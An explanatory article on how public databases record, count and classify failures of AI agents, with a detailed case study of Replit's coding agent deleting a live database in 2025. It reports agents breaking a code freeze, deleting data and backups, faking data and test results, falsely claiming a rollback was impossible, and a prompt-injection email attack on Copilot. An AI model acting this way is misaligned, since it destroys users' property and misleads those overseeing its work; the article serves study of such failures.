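# Documented failures of AI agents: how they are collected, classified and counted, and what the records can show

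## AI agents, failures and the databases that record them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal that a user has set. For example, an agent can send an email itself, while a chatbot can draft one for a person to send. People use agents to write and run software, tidy inboxes, buy things and answer customers. Some of these agents have deleted data, gone beyond their instructions or done their work badly for a while before anyone noticed. Volunteers, universities, companies and at least one intergovernmental body collect such cases in public databases, which researchers and journalists use to work out how often different kinds of failure occur. Those figures depend heavily on what the collectors counted as a failure and what a single database entry represents.

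### How an agent works, and where it can fail

A user might ask an AI agent to move Thursday's dentist appointment to next week. The agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that produces text in response to text. The model can't open a calendar by itself. The software around it, called the harness or scaffolding, gathers the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a list of the available tools, and passes them to the model. The model has only this information, called the context, and what it learned in training.

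The model then produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that requests, say, Thursday's calendar entries. The harness checks whether the agent has permission to read the calendar, runs the call and adds the result to the context. The model then produces its next call. After half a dozen rounds, the agent has found the dentist's address in an old email, written to the practice, read the reply, changed the calendar and told the user that the appointment is now on Tuesday at ten. Engineers call the log of these steps a trace.

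Almost any of these steps can go wrong, and often the fault lies outside the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the causes under three headings. One of these, system factors, covers the training, the system prompt and the harness, which are all in place before the user types anything. If the system prompt omits today's date, the agent may get "next week" wrong. If the harness passes on only part of a long email, the agent may miss the line about the practice closing on Tuesdays. The paper's example is a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it never receives all the error messages.

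Contextual factors are specific to the job. There may be two appointments on Thursday. The calendar service may refuse requests after too many in a minute, and the agent may carry on without the answer. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that gives generic advice whenever such a limit cuts it off from the order history. Permissions are also a contextual factor. The agent may well have the right to delete a whole calendar when it only needs to move one appointment. An email in the inbox may also contain text that a stranger wrote to look like an instruction to the agent, which is known as prompt injection.

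In the remaining cases, the agent has what it needs but still makes a mistake, such as misreading the dentist's reply or reporting success after an email has bounced. Ezell and colleagues call these cognitive errors. They place them last in the causal chain, after the other factors and closest to the harm, but acknowledge that the line between system and context can blur. The same failure can therefore involve both a mistake by the model and permissions that were too wide, which is one reason people disagree about where most failures come from.

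### Failed tasks, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

Most of what can go wrong with the dentist's appointment harms nobody. For example, the agent might book Wednesday by mistake, and the user notices and changes it back. Public databases mostly leave out failed tasks like this. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) generally excludes model errors that stay inside testing or private drafting, routine downtime and ordinary inconvenience.

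A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything in the message. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue devoted to agent cases, classes this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer, although the paper it cites for the case has "real-world" in its title.

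For the other two terms most people start from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Under the definitions in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm must be of one of four kinds:

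- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, with the same four harms.

The deletion at PocketOS, a rental-management platform, was clearly an incident. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inside the programming tool Cursor deleted the company's production database (the live one its customers depended on) and every backup. The outage lasted 30 hours. An entry of 6 December 2026 in the OECD's *AIM*, the monitor's live listing, describes a hazard. An Indian company had tested the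 KAL, an attack drone that manages its own mission and can fly without GPS. The test hurt nobody, but using such a weapon in a war plausibly would.

Vulnerabilities and hazards overlap because the OECD's definition of a hazard covers circumstances as well as events. A newly discovered weakness can therefore enter its monitor as a hazard, as happened in December 2026 after unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic had found flaws in encryption methods.

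Authorities also disagree about whether an event must cause harm to count as an incident. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the OECD and the EU's AI Act reserve the word "incident" for events that have caused harm. The AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm", and the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, accepts events that only potentially cause harm. A near miss can therefore be an incident in one collection and a hazard in another.

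Whether an event counts as a near harm depends partly on what prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously. The event is a near harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. By the same reasoning, an event could qualify for the database if a user shuts down an agent halfway through a deletion, but probably not if the agent's harness blocks the deletion.

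The labels also do not always follow the definitions. In December 2026 the OECD's monitor carried an entry on a romance scam in Taiwan that used AI-generated images. Bank staff and police stepped in before the 81-year-old target lost any money. This looks like a hazard under the OECD's definition, but the monitor's software labelled it an incident, with the explanation that the harm was "narrowly averted".

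### The four general repositories

Four public repositories cover AI failures of every kind, and agent cases sit in them alongside deepfake scams and robotaxi collisions.

The Responsible AI Collaborative is the steward of the AI Incident Database (AIID), according to the database's *Contact and Follow* page. Its editors work from public documents such as news stories, court filings and company disclosures, some of which members of the public submit. Each entry, known as an incident ID, covers a single event or a bounded episode, and the editors attach every document about it as a "report". The database's *AI agent systems* page lists 34 reports for Incident 1263, a spying campaign in which a group linked to the Chinese state reportedly used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. By 19 September 2026, the numbering had reached 1697 for incidents and 7977 for reports, according to the *Welcome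 to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page.

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) initiative runs the repository of the same name. Its editors compile entries by hand from public sources and accept submissions. An entry may describe an incident or, as Kumar and colleagues note, a controversy, and the technology involved may be an ordinary algorithm or automated system.

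The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is a project of the organisation's expert group on AI incidents, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. It uses only news articles. A commercial service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Each entry covers one or more of these groups, and in early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,672 entries. Some are not events in the ordinary sense. One recent entry records a warning by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, about human extinction. Another combines a humanoid robot that Samsung planned to unveil, draft Chinese rules on emotional attachment to robots, and a Chinese arms maker's military robots.

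The MIT AI Incident Tracker, run by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, takes all its incidents from the AIID and uses a language model to label each by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. The initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page gives the total as 1,600. Citing the AIID and the tracker as independent sources therefore counts the same cases twice. The initiative is still testing the labels. For its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human reviewers separately rated ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models agreed more closely with the reviewers' eventual consensus than the reviewers had with each other, though ten incidents are too few to settle much.

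The OECD's list is more than eleven times as long as the AIID's, but this is weak evidence that it covers more failures. The OECD list includes hazards, as well as warnings and product tests that the AIID's editors would normally reject.

Agents account for a small part of the recorded incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incident IDs that the AIID added between May and July 2026 into broad themes. Eleven fall under "agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse", and 27 under scams and impersonation. Even the eleven include cases in which people used AI to commit crimes, such as a group that allegedly built phishing sites with Google's Gemini. Atherton warns against treating the group sizes as frequencies, since they partly reflect what the editors happened to be researching.

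### What a general entry leaves out about an agent

Each of these repositories needed a single scheme that covered facial recognition, chatbots and self-driving cars. The AIID's four core fields are the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The OECD's fields include the industry, the type of harm and the people affected. These fields are enough to establish who was harmed and whose product was involved, but when the system is an agent, an investigator also needs to know what it was allowed to do, which tools it had, and whether a person approved the action that caused the damage.

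The PocketOS incident is an example of this gap. A reader of the OECD's summary learns the model, the programming tool, the nine seconds and the 30 hours, and that the agent had misinterpreted "a routine task". The summary doesn't cover whose credentials the agent used, why they gave access to the backups as well as the live database, or whether anyone had to confirm a deletion. What the company should fix depends on these details. Possible fixes include narrower credentials and a compulsory confirmation step, neither of which requires a better model.

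Two repositories sometimes give different impressions of what an agent did. In March 2026, employees at Meta had access for about two hours to company and user data that they weren't authorised to see. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) describes a "rogue" agent that gave inaccurate advice and "acted without approval". The AI Incident Database's title for the same event, in *Report 7169* (2026), is more cautious and describes an agent that "reportedly gave advice" that allegedly exposed the data. The OECD's phrase could apply whether the agent changed the access settings itself or an employee changed them on its advice. A researcher counting unauthorised actions by agents would need to know which happened, because in the second case a person took the step that exposed the data.

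The AIID has moved some way towards recording such things. In the October 2026 version of their guide, Atherton and McGregor reserve the tag "AI agent systems" for cases with evidence of consequential action over several steps, however the system is marketed, and they ask editors to describe the authority it exercised. But that description must share a paragraph of roughly 500 characters with everything else about the event, and free text is harder to sort or count than a separate field. The database also hosts optional classification schemes, one of which includes a judgement about autonomy, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, told TIME that lumping different technologies together without a comprehensive structure makes it very hard to see patterns across the data.

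Adding more fields would have limited benefit, because the sources often lack the facts to fill them. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public databases depend on voluntary, publicly available information, which seldom includes an agent's written reasoning, browsing history or activity logs. The companies that build and run agents are the ones in a position to keep those records. Kumar and colleagues gave their registry a field for the agent's tool access, but its value is "unknown" in all 487 records.

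## How a public report becomes a database record

Researchers who study agent failures rarely observe them directly and instead start from news stories, court filings or security notices. There are two common ways to turn these reports into a dataset. One is to search the raw sources and write new records, as Kumar and colleagues did for the Agent Incident Registry. The other is to filter existing repositories for cases involving agents. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this with the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database (AIID) in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. Both teams published the number of cases at each step, so readers can see where cases were dropped.

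### Building a registry from raw sources

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 source channels, including existing incident databases, public lists of software vulnerabilities, security researchers' write-ups, companies' own disclosures, academic demonstrations, press reports and court records. According to the registry's website, Agent Incident Registry (2026), the team gathered leads by type of source and never by type of attack. This is a sensible precaution, because searching for "prompt injection", for example, would tend to inflate its share of the records. The choice of sources also affects which incidents are found. Several of the channels are places where security researchers publish, and 285 of the 487 final records are reported vulnerabilities or researchers' demonstrations.

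An event qualified only if an AI system acted, was attacked, produced output that a person then acted on, or was security-tested. It also had to involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. The team excluded deepfakes, disputes over training data, and cases where someone only tricked a chatbot into producing forbidden text. They included physical machines, so 44 of the records concern systems without generative AI, such as self-driving vehicles.

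The search produced 602 candidates. Many overlapped, since a company's notice, a researcher's blog post and several news stories can all describe one flaw. To find these duplicates, the team looked for matching identifiers, shared sources or quotations, the same vendor and date, and similar titles. One person, the curator, reviewed every proposed match. Merging removed 115 duplicates and left 487 records. The team kept a list of which record each candidate went into so that others can audit the merging.

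Another 52 leads, beyond the 602, are in quarantine and excluded from all statistics because the team couldn't retrieve a source for them. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it favours events whose sources stay online.

### What a quotation proves

Each record in the registry needs at least one source that the team retrieved and a sentence quoted verbatim from it that establishes the event or vulnerability. This excludes cases known only from hearsay. The team preferred sources close to the event, such as the vendor, the researcher who found the flaw, a court or a regulator. When they could find only second-hand reporting, they could still admit the record with medium confidence. The registry has 30 such records, and the other 457 have high confidence.

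Some details of a "high confidence" record may still be unverified. Kumar and colleagues point out that a quotation shows that a source made a claim but doesn't validate every detail of it. They didn't reproduce the failures themselves.

A well-known case from July 2025 shows how an accurate quotation can mislead. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building software with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent had deleted his live database although he had told it not to change anything. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the agent had also said a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. He then found that the rollback worked.

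If a curator had copied only the part about the rollback being impossible, the quotation would be genuine, but a reader would think the data was gone for good. The record would quote an article, which quoted a post, which relayed text that the agent had generated. Even if everyone copied that text exactly, the agent's original statement could still be false.

More articles about an incident don't necessarily add independent evidence. *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database has five press reports attached. Three attribute the story to Lemkin, so on the central facts they are closer to one source than to three. The headlines of the other two mention an apology from Replit's chief executive. The apology is much better evidence that something went badly wrong, because a company has little reason to apologise for an event that didn't happen.

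Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, the AIID records public allegations of harm and doesn't adjudicate them. The description in the Replit entry accordingly uses "reportedly" three times. It lists "significant data loss" and the agent's false statement about the rollback, but doesn't specify how much data was still missing after the rollback worked.

Kumar and colleagues declare that their employer, the software company Anaconda, sells agent-security products, and they call this a conflict of interest relevant to their collection and coding decisions. On 4 August 2026, about a month before the team froze the dataset, Anaconda (2026) announced that it had acquired Enkrypt AI, the security firm that hosts the registry. Companies that sell such products benefit when customers worry about agents. A single curator decided which cases were in scope, and the team plans a correction process independent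 of the employer, but it wasn't running when they froze the data.

However, the paper repeatedly warns against treating its counts as measures of risk, which is probably the use that would help sales most. The conflict of interest seems like a good reason to audit the borderline decisions but only a weak reason to distrust the individual records, which anyone can check by following the links.

### Filtering existing repositories

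Wang and colleagues began with 3,754 entries, of which 2,249 came from AIAAIC and 1,505 from the AIID, as both stood on 17 June 2026. Editors had already read the press reports and grouped them by event. The difficulty was finding the agents, because the title of an entry often doesn't mention one. The team used three routes:

- They took product names from AIAAIC's "system name" field, checked more than 400 of them by hand against their definition of an agent, and retrieved every entry about the 98 products that passed.
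- They retrieved every entry with the tag "agentic".
- They searched the titles for the words "agent" and "bot".

Together these routes produced 979 entries. The team removed 29 duplicates that appeared in both repositories, which left 950. Duplicates made up about 3% of these entries, compared with 19% of Kumar and colleagues' candidates (115 of 602). The lower share is to be expected, because other editors had already merged most of the duplicates.

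The team then checked each of the 950 against its linked news stories and excluded 255, leaving 695 incidents. In 135 of the excluded cases, the subject wasn't an agent or wasn't a deployed system. In 52, the agent hadn't caused any failure or harm. In the other 68, the harm didn't come from the agent's interaction with people who used or encountered it, as when the complaint was about training data. Two members of the team screened the same 50 candidates to check that they applied the rules alike, and they mostly agreed. They divided up the rest.

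These rules would exclude much of the Agent Incident Registry. For example, the registry lists the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot as a demonstration, but the attack would probably fail Wang and colleagues' test of actual failure or harm. The AIID's editors would normally reject it too, because their guide excludes proof-of-concept attacks that neither harmed anyone nor came close to doing so.

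Wang and colleagues were more permissive about what counts as an agent. They included any AI system that perceives inputs, reasons with some autonomy and acts towards a user's goals, and they kept cases with little autonomy as a baseline. Their 695 incidents therefore include an Amazon Alexa speaker that played music at full volume at two in the morning, a false news alert from Apple, and an image generator that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. They placed 453 of the 695 in the lower of two autonomy bands, where a person takes part at each step. If "AI agent" means software that works through a task by itself, citing the study for "695 failures of AI agents" probably overstates the number by a factor of two or more.

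### The cases a search misses

The three routes did not retrieve 2,775 entries. To check for missed cases, Wang and colleagues screened a random sample of 280 of these under the same rules and found that 23 (8.2%) belonged in the corpus.

If the same share holds for all the unretrieved entries, the search missed about 228 incidents (23 ÷ 280 × 2,775). Because the sample had only 280 entries, sampling error alone could put the number anywhere from about 150 to 330. Adding 228 to the 695 gives roughly 923 eligible incidents, of which the search found about three quarters.

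The list of products came only from AIAAIC, which may be part of the explanation. An agent that appeared only in the AIID needed the right tag or the right word in its entry's title to become a candidate. This is consistent with 28.5% of AIAAIC's entries becoming candidates, compared with 20.5% of the AIID's, but it isn't conclusive because the two repositories also collect somewhat different things.

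Wang and colleagues ran the check mainly to find out whether the missed incidents would need a new category in their scheme, and none of the 23 did. This is fairly reassuring about common types of failure, since a new type that made up an eighth of the missed cases would very probably have appeared at least once among the 23. A rarer type could easily have been absent. The missing quarter is a bigger problem for counting failures, because it consists of incidents whose product wasn't on the list and whose title and tags didn't suggest an agent, so it isn't a random sample.

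Kumar and colleagues couldn't run the same check because there is no complete list of web pages from which to sample the ones they didn't find. Duplicates might seem to offer another way to estimate how many events are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next. By analogy, if new sources keep turning up events already in the registry, few events may remain to be found.

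The simple version of this method requires sources to find events independently, but news outlets and vulnerability lists often copy one another. When one of them covers an event, the others are more likely to include it too. Events that companies kept quiet appear in none of them. Kumar and colleagues say their duplicates can't show how many events nobody disclosed or found. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' check covers only incidents that were already somewhere in the two repositories, so it can't detect those that no editor ever entered.

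The two datasets overlap. Kumar and colleagues' 17 channels included existing incident databases, and the Replit deletion is in both datasets. Adding 487 to 695 would count it twice, along with an unknown number of other incidents.

### What counts as one record

In the Agent Incident Registry, a record can stand for an event, a campaign, a coordinated security notice or a single vulnerability, regardless of the number of victims. One record covers a research demonstration that led to more than 30,000 genuine downloads, and another covers a demonstration in which an attacker's code ran on the machines of 16 people who hadn't agreed to it.

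Wang and colleagues' corpus is just as uneven. In one incident, a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared while Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork was tidying a desktop. In another, a coding agent from the company Lovable wrote a faulty access check that ended up in more than 170 applications, one of which exposed 18,697 user records. Both incidents have the same weight in any percentage calculated from the corpus.

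The right unit for a record isn't obvious. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the whole scandal as one incident or each family's case as a separate one. The dates are also hard to fix, because it's unclear when the faulty algorithm entered the process, and for families whose children went into foster care, the harm didn't end on any particular day.

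Recording every victim separately would also overwhelm the editors. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) asked whether each mistake should be a new incident when a facial recognition system at a military checkpoint repeatedly misidentifies people. They proposed calling the repetitions "variants". A variant involves the same system as a known incident, with the same causes and similar harms, and the AIID files it under the first case. In their numbering scheme, the third variant of incident 40 would be 40.3. Because variants don't add to the number of incidents, the total is better at showing how many different failures have become known than how often any of them happens.

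Editors still have a lot of discretion. Under the October 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor, which postdates Wang and colleagues' copy of the database, a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry belongs to the original incident. But editors may open a new incident for what is technically a variant if merging the two would hide differences in the people, places or responses involved. They may also create one record for a campaign and another for a single event within it. This makes both easier to find, but a researcher who adds up the incidents will count that event twice.

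A similar problem arises in the Agent Incident Registry when researchers publish a weakness and criminals later exploit it. Kumar and colleagues create a second record for the attack only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question about whether it harmed anyone.

### One set of press reports, five totals

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. An agent called Broom tidies people's hard drives, and a faulty update causes it to delete files it should keep. Eight articles cover the failure. Three are about a photographer who lost her wedding pictures, two are about a dentist who lost patient files, and one is about an accountant who lost tax records. In the seventh, Broom's maker admits that the update deleted files belonging to 2,000 customers, including these three. The eighth reports that the photographer is suing. A ninth article describes an unrelated failure,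 in which a purchasing agent paid a company's supplier twice and the supplier kept the money.

A researcher wants to know how many agent failures there were, and what share of them were deletions.

| What gets a record | Deletions | Double payments | Total | Share that are deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each article | 8 | 1 | 9 | 89% |
| Each event with an identified victim | 3 | 1 | 4 | 75% |
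| Each such event, plus the faulty update as a whole | 4 | 1 | 5 | 80% |
| Each underlying fault | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Each affected customer | 2,000 | 1 | 2,001 | more than 99% |

The articles are the same in every row. Kumar and colleagues' rules would probably produce the total of two, because they give a campaign one record however many people it affects. The AIID's editors could defend two, four or five, depending on whether they treated the dentist and the accountant as variants and whether they gave the update its own record. A researcher who searches a news archive and forgets to merge the results will count articles, which no serious database would do.

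The most useful total depends on the purpose. An engineer at Broom has one fault to fix, while an insurer has 2,000 customers who might make a claim.

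## How researchers sort failures into categories

The failures in the Broom example were easy to categorise as deletions because the agent had clearly deleted things, such as someone's wedding pictures. But "deletion" only describes what the agent did. The same failure could just as correctly be categorised by why it happened ("faulty update"), how people noticed it ("reported by customers"), whom it harmed ("small businesses") or where the interaction between the agent and its users failed ("no way to undo").

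Published schemes differ mainly in whether they record causes, consequences or behaviour. Sidhu and colleagues describe several that the AIID and the MIT tracker use. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme covers causes. Coders record what the system was for, what technology it used and which technical fault made it misbehave, and mark each answer as "known" or "potential". MIT's causal taxonomy is coarser and records which entity caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and when it arose. The AI Harm Framework, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers consequences and separates tangible from intangible harm. Other schemes rate behaviour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for example, scores overreach and deception.

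The AIID hosts several classification schemes side by side, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues consider conflicting classifications less of a problem than conflicting definitions of "incident". A legal definition determines who has to report what, so regulators eventually need to agree on one, whereas a database can easily hold two classifications of the same event. This seems right as long as each scheme sticks to one kind of description, but many informal lists of agent failures mix several.

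### Context blindness, rogue action and silent degradation

Three labels that practitioners use show the problem. Context blindness means an agent acts without information the task required, because the information was missing, stale, dropped or ignored. A rogue action is one the user had not authorised or had forbidden, whatever the reason. Silent degradation means the agent's work gets worse or fails without an error or alarm.

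Context blindness is a cause, rogue action is a behaviour, and silent degradation mostly describes how people find out about a failure. All three labels can apply to the same failure, as when an agent never receives the instruction "leave the archive alone", deletes the archive and reports that everything went well.

The labels have no agreed definitions and seem to have grown out of informal usage. Companies that sell tools for agents use similar terms in their own ways. ContextQA's *Cost of AI agent failures* lists "context and memory drift", "unsafe autonomous decision" and "silent success" among its failure types. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue* uses "rogue" for a collection that also includes exploits and attack patterns. Its category of "uncontrolled agents" covers agents that act unsafely because they misunderstood their instructions, which others might well call context blindness. Readers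 therefore can't compare one company's percentage of "rogue" failures with another's without checking what each included.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, and the case is a useful test of these labels because both Lemkin and Replit described it publicly. Lemkin had spent more than 100 hours over nine days "vibe coding", or describing software in ordinary language and letting an agent write it. He was building an app around a database of business contacts. The agent used two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*.

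Lemkin had problems with the agent before the deletion. On the eighth day, he posted that it kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. He also said it had misreported a unit test, a small automatic check that a piece of code works. In a later video, he described a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created.

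On the ninth day, during a code freeze (a ban on changes) he had ordered, Lemkin found the live records gone. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, published by his company, SaaStr, reports the loss of 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. According to the account, the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries returned no results. The agent could reach the live data because Replit apps then used a single database for both testing and real customers, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

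Some of these details first came from the agent. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent gave the record counts when Lemkin questioned it, and also wrote that it had "panicked". A language model asked to explain a mistake will usually produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it is true, and this agent had just produced a series of false reports. The counts are fairly credible because SaaStr repeated them after recovering its data. The explanation about empty queries may have no source other than the agent.

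Lemkin's exact instructions are also uncertain. SaaStr's account says that he gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. But The Register quotes his remark about the eleven warnings directly after mentioning the fictional people, so the warnings may have been about the fake data. The Stack notes that he didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The deletion isn't in dispute. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the agent "deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible.

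The agent had wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Masad attributed this to the agent's lack of access to the proper internal documentation. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said all along that a rollback also reverses database changes. Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Nolan credits Lemkin, while an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. SaaStr describes the recovery as successful and mentions no permanently lost records.

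Within 72 hours Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, make it easier to restore an earlier version, and give the agent access to the documentation. It would also add a planning mode, in which users could discuss a project without the agent changing anything. Replit still separates the databases, and its *Create production database when publishing* describes this as standard for apps on the company's current database system.

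The freeze problem was harder to fix. On 20 July Lemkin reported that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds, and SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce one. But he still kept using agents, and by 2026 he was running the company with three people and at least 21 agents, according to SaaStr's *A Deep Dive with the Replit Team on Our Agents*.

### Coding the deletion

"Rogue action" is the easiest label to apply, because Lemkin had forbidden changes and the agent made one.

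"Context blindness" fits the false statement about the rollback, if Masad was right about the missing documentation. It may also fit the deletion, depending on how broadly a researcher reads "ignored" in the definition. The agent had apparently received the instruction to freeze the code. If ignoring an instruction counts as context blindness, almost every broken instruction will get both labels, and the two categories will be hard to tell apart.

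"Silent degradation" fits the fake data and the misreported test, since neither set off an alarm. A researcher whose record starts with the deletion would leave both out, but could still apply the label to the deletion itself, because Lemkin seems to have discovered it by looking and not from a warning.

The Agent Incident Registry's "class" field records how an event came to light, with four possible values: an attack or attempted attack in the wild, a vulnerability that someone responsibly disclosed, a research demonstration, or a safety failure. The Replit deletion fits the definition of a safety failure because no adversary triggered it. A separate yes-or-no field records realized harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. The deletion counts as realized harm, and Lemkin's temporary loss gets the same value as a permanent one would.

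Kumar and colleagues sort autonomy into four levels, based on what the agent did in the event, regardless of how the company markets it. They class Replit's agent as semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a task that Lemkin had given it. Their example of full autonomy is a bot that continuously monitored incoming text and published its own posts with nobody checking them.

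The registry also tags records with the ten agent categories published by OWASP, a software security organisation. In brief, Kumar and colleagues apply them as follows:

- Agent goal hijack: an attacker's text redirects the agent.
- Tool misuse and exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its granted privileges.
- Identity and privilege abuse: the agent or an attacker abuses credentials, delegated authority or inherited permissions.
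- Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: a plugin, package, model or other component is hostile or compromised.
- Unexpected code execution: code runs somewhere it shouldn't have been able to.
- Memory and context poisoning: corrupted stored information affects the agent's later decisions.
- Insecure inter-agent communication: someone fakes, intercepts or alters messages between agents.
- Cascading failures: a fault spreads beyond the place where it began.
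- Human-agent trust exploitation: a person relies on wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful step.
- Rogue agents: an agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope.

At least two of these categories plausibly fit the Replit case. The agent had the technical privileges to delete the database, which suggests tool misuse, but Lemkin had not authorised the deletion, which suggests rogue agents. The registry's "rogue agents" category covers more than agents that disobey their users, because it also includes agents that attackers operate.

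Wang and colleagues use the deletion as an example of "insufficient control", meaning that users can't easily pause, redirect or constrain an agent. This category describes Lemkin's position more than the agent's behaviour. He could type a prohibition, but the model received it in the same way as all his other instructions, and nothing enforced it. An engineer might respond to the label "rogue action" by looking for a better-behaved model, but would be more likely to respond to "insufficient control" by adding a technical restriction on what the agent can do.

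### Wang and colleagues' twelve failure modes

Insufficient control is one of twelve failure modes that Wang and colleagues derived from their 695 incidents. They arrange the modes by the stage at which the interaction between people and the agent broke down.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it is acting | 88 |
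| | Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 224 |
| | Limited visibility | Users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 38 |
| | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 |
| | Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 261 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 |
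| | No timely intervention | People can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it taking effect | 60 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, and it doesn't work | 42 |
| | No effective repair | The people affected can't undo the action or put it right | 42 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | Over repeated use, the agent moves away from its role or from what the user wants | 56 |
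| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose gradually extends to others | 44 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | Users come to depend on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they used to manage | 54 |

The stages come from guidelines for human-AI interaction that Saleema Amershi and colleagues published in 2019. Those guidelines also had an opening stage, about what users should know before they start. Wang and colleagues merged it into "during interaction" because users of agents kept facing the same questions during the work.

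The researchers developed the modes from the incidents. Two of them took 200 random cases, wrote a short description of what had broken down in each, and grouped similar descriptions within each stage. The whole team then discussed the groups and changed those that didn't work. For example, they separated "no timely intervention" from "intervention or handoff failure" because users had no chance to act in the first, while somebody acted and failed in the second. They also moved a group of cases in which users couldn't tell what an agent could access into boundary violation.

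The two researchers recoded the 200 cases after each revision, and the definitions settled after more than sixteen rounds. Each failure mode had to be defined by something observable in the source reports, so coders didn't need to guess what an agent "intended".

All twelve failure modes occurred at both low and high autonomy. However, about two thirds of the incidents involved low autonomy, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they might have categorized the failures differently if most incidents had involved autonomous agents.

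### Measuring whether coders agree

Percentages from a classification scheme mean little if another researcher would have labelled the cases differently. Researchers usually check this by having two people label the same cases independently and calculating Cohen's kappa, which measures how much they agree beyond what would be expected by chance.

Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and decide whether each involved a rogue action. Both choose "yes" for 10 incidents and "no" for 80. They disagree on the other 10, and each coder chooses "yes" for five of those. They agree on 90% of the incidents, which seems high.

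But each coder chose "yes" only 15 times. Two people who handed out 15 "yes" labels at random would both choose "yes" in about 2% of cases (0.15 × 0.15) and "no" in about 72% (0.85 × 0.85). Before rounding, the total is 74.5%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

If each coder had instead chosen "yes" for half the incidents, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa is therefore especially useful for rare labels, where coders can agree most of the time just by choosing "no".

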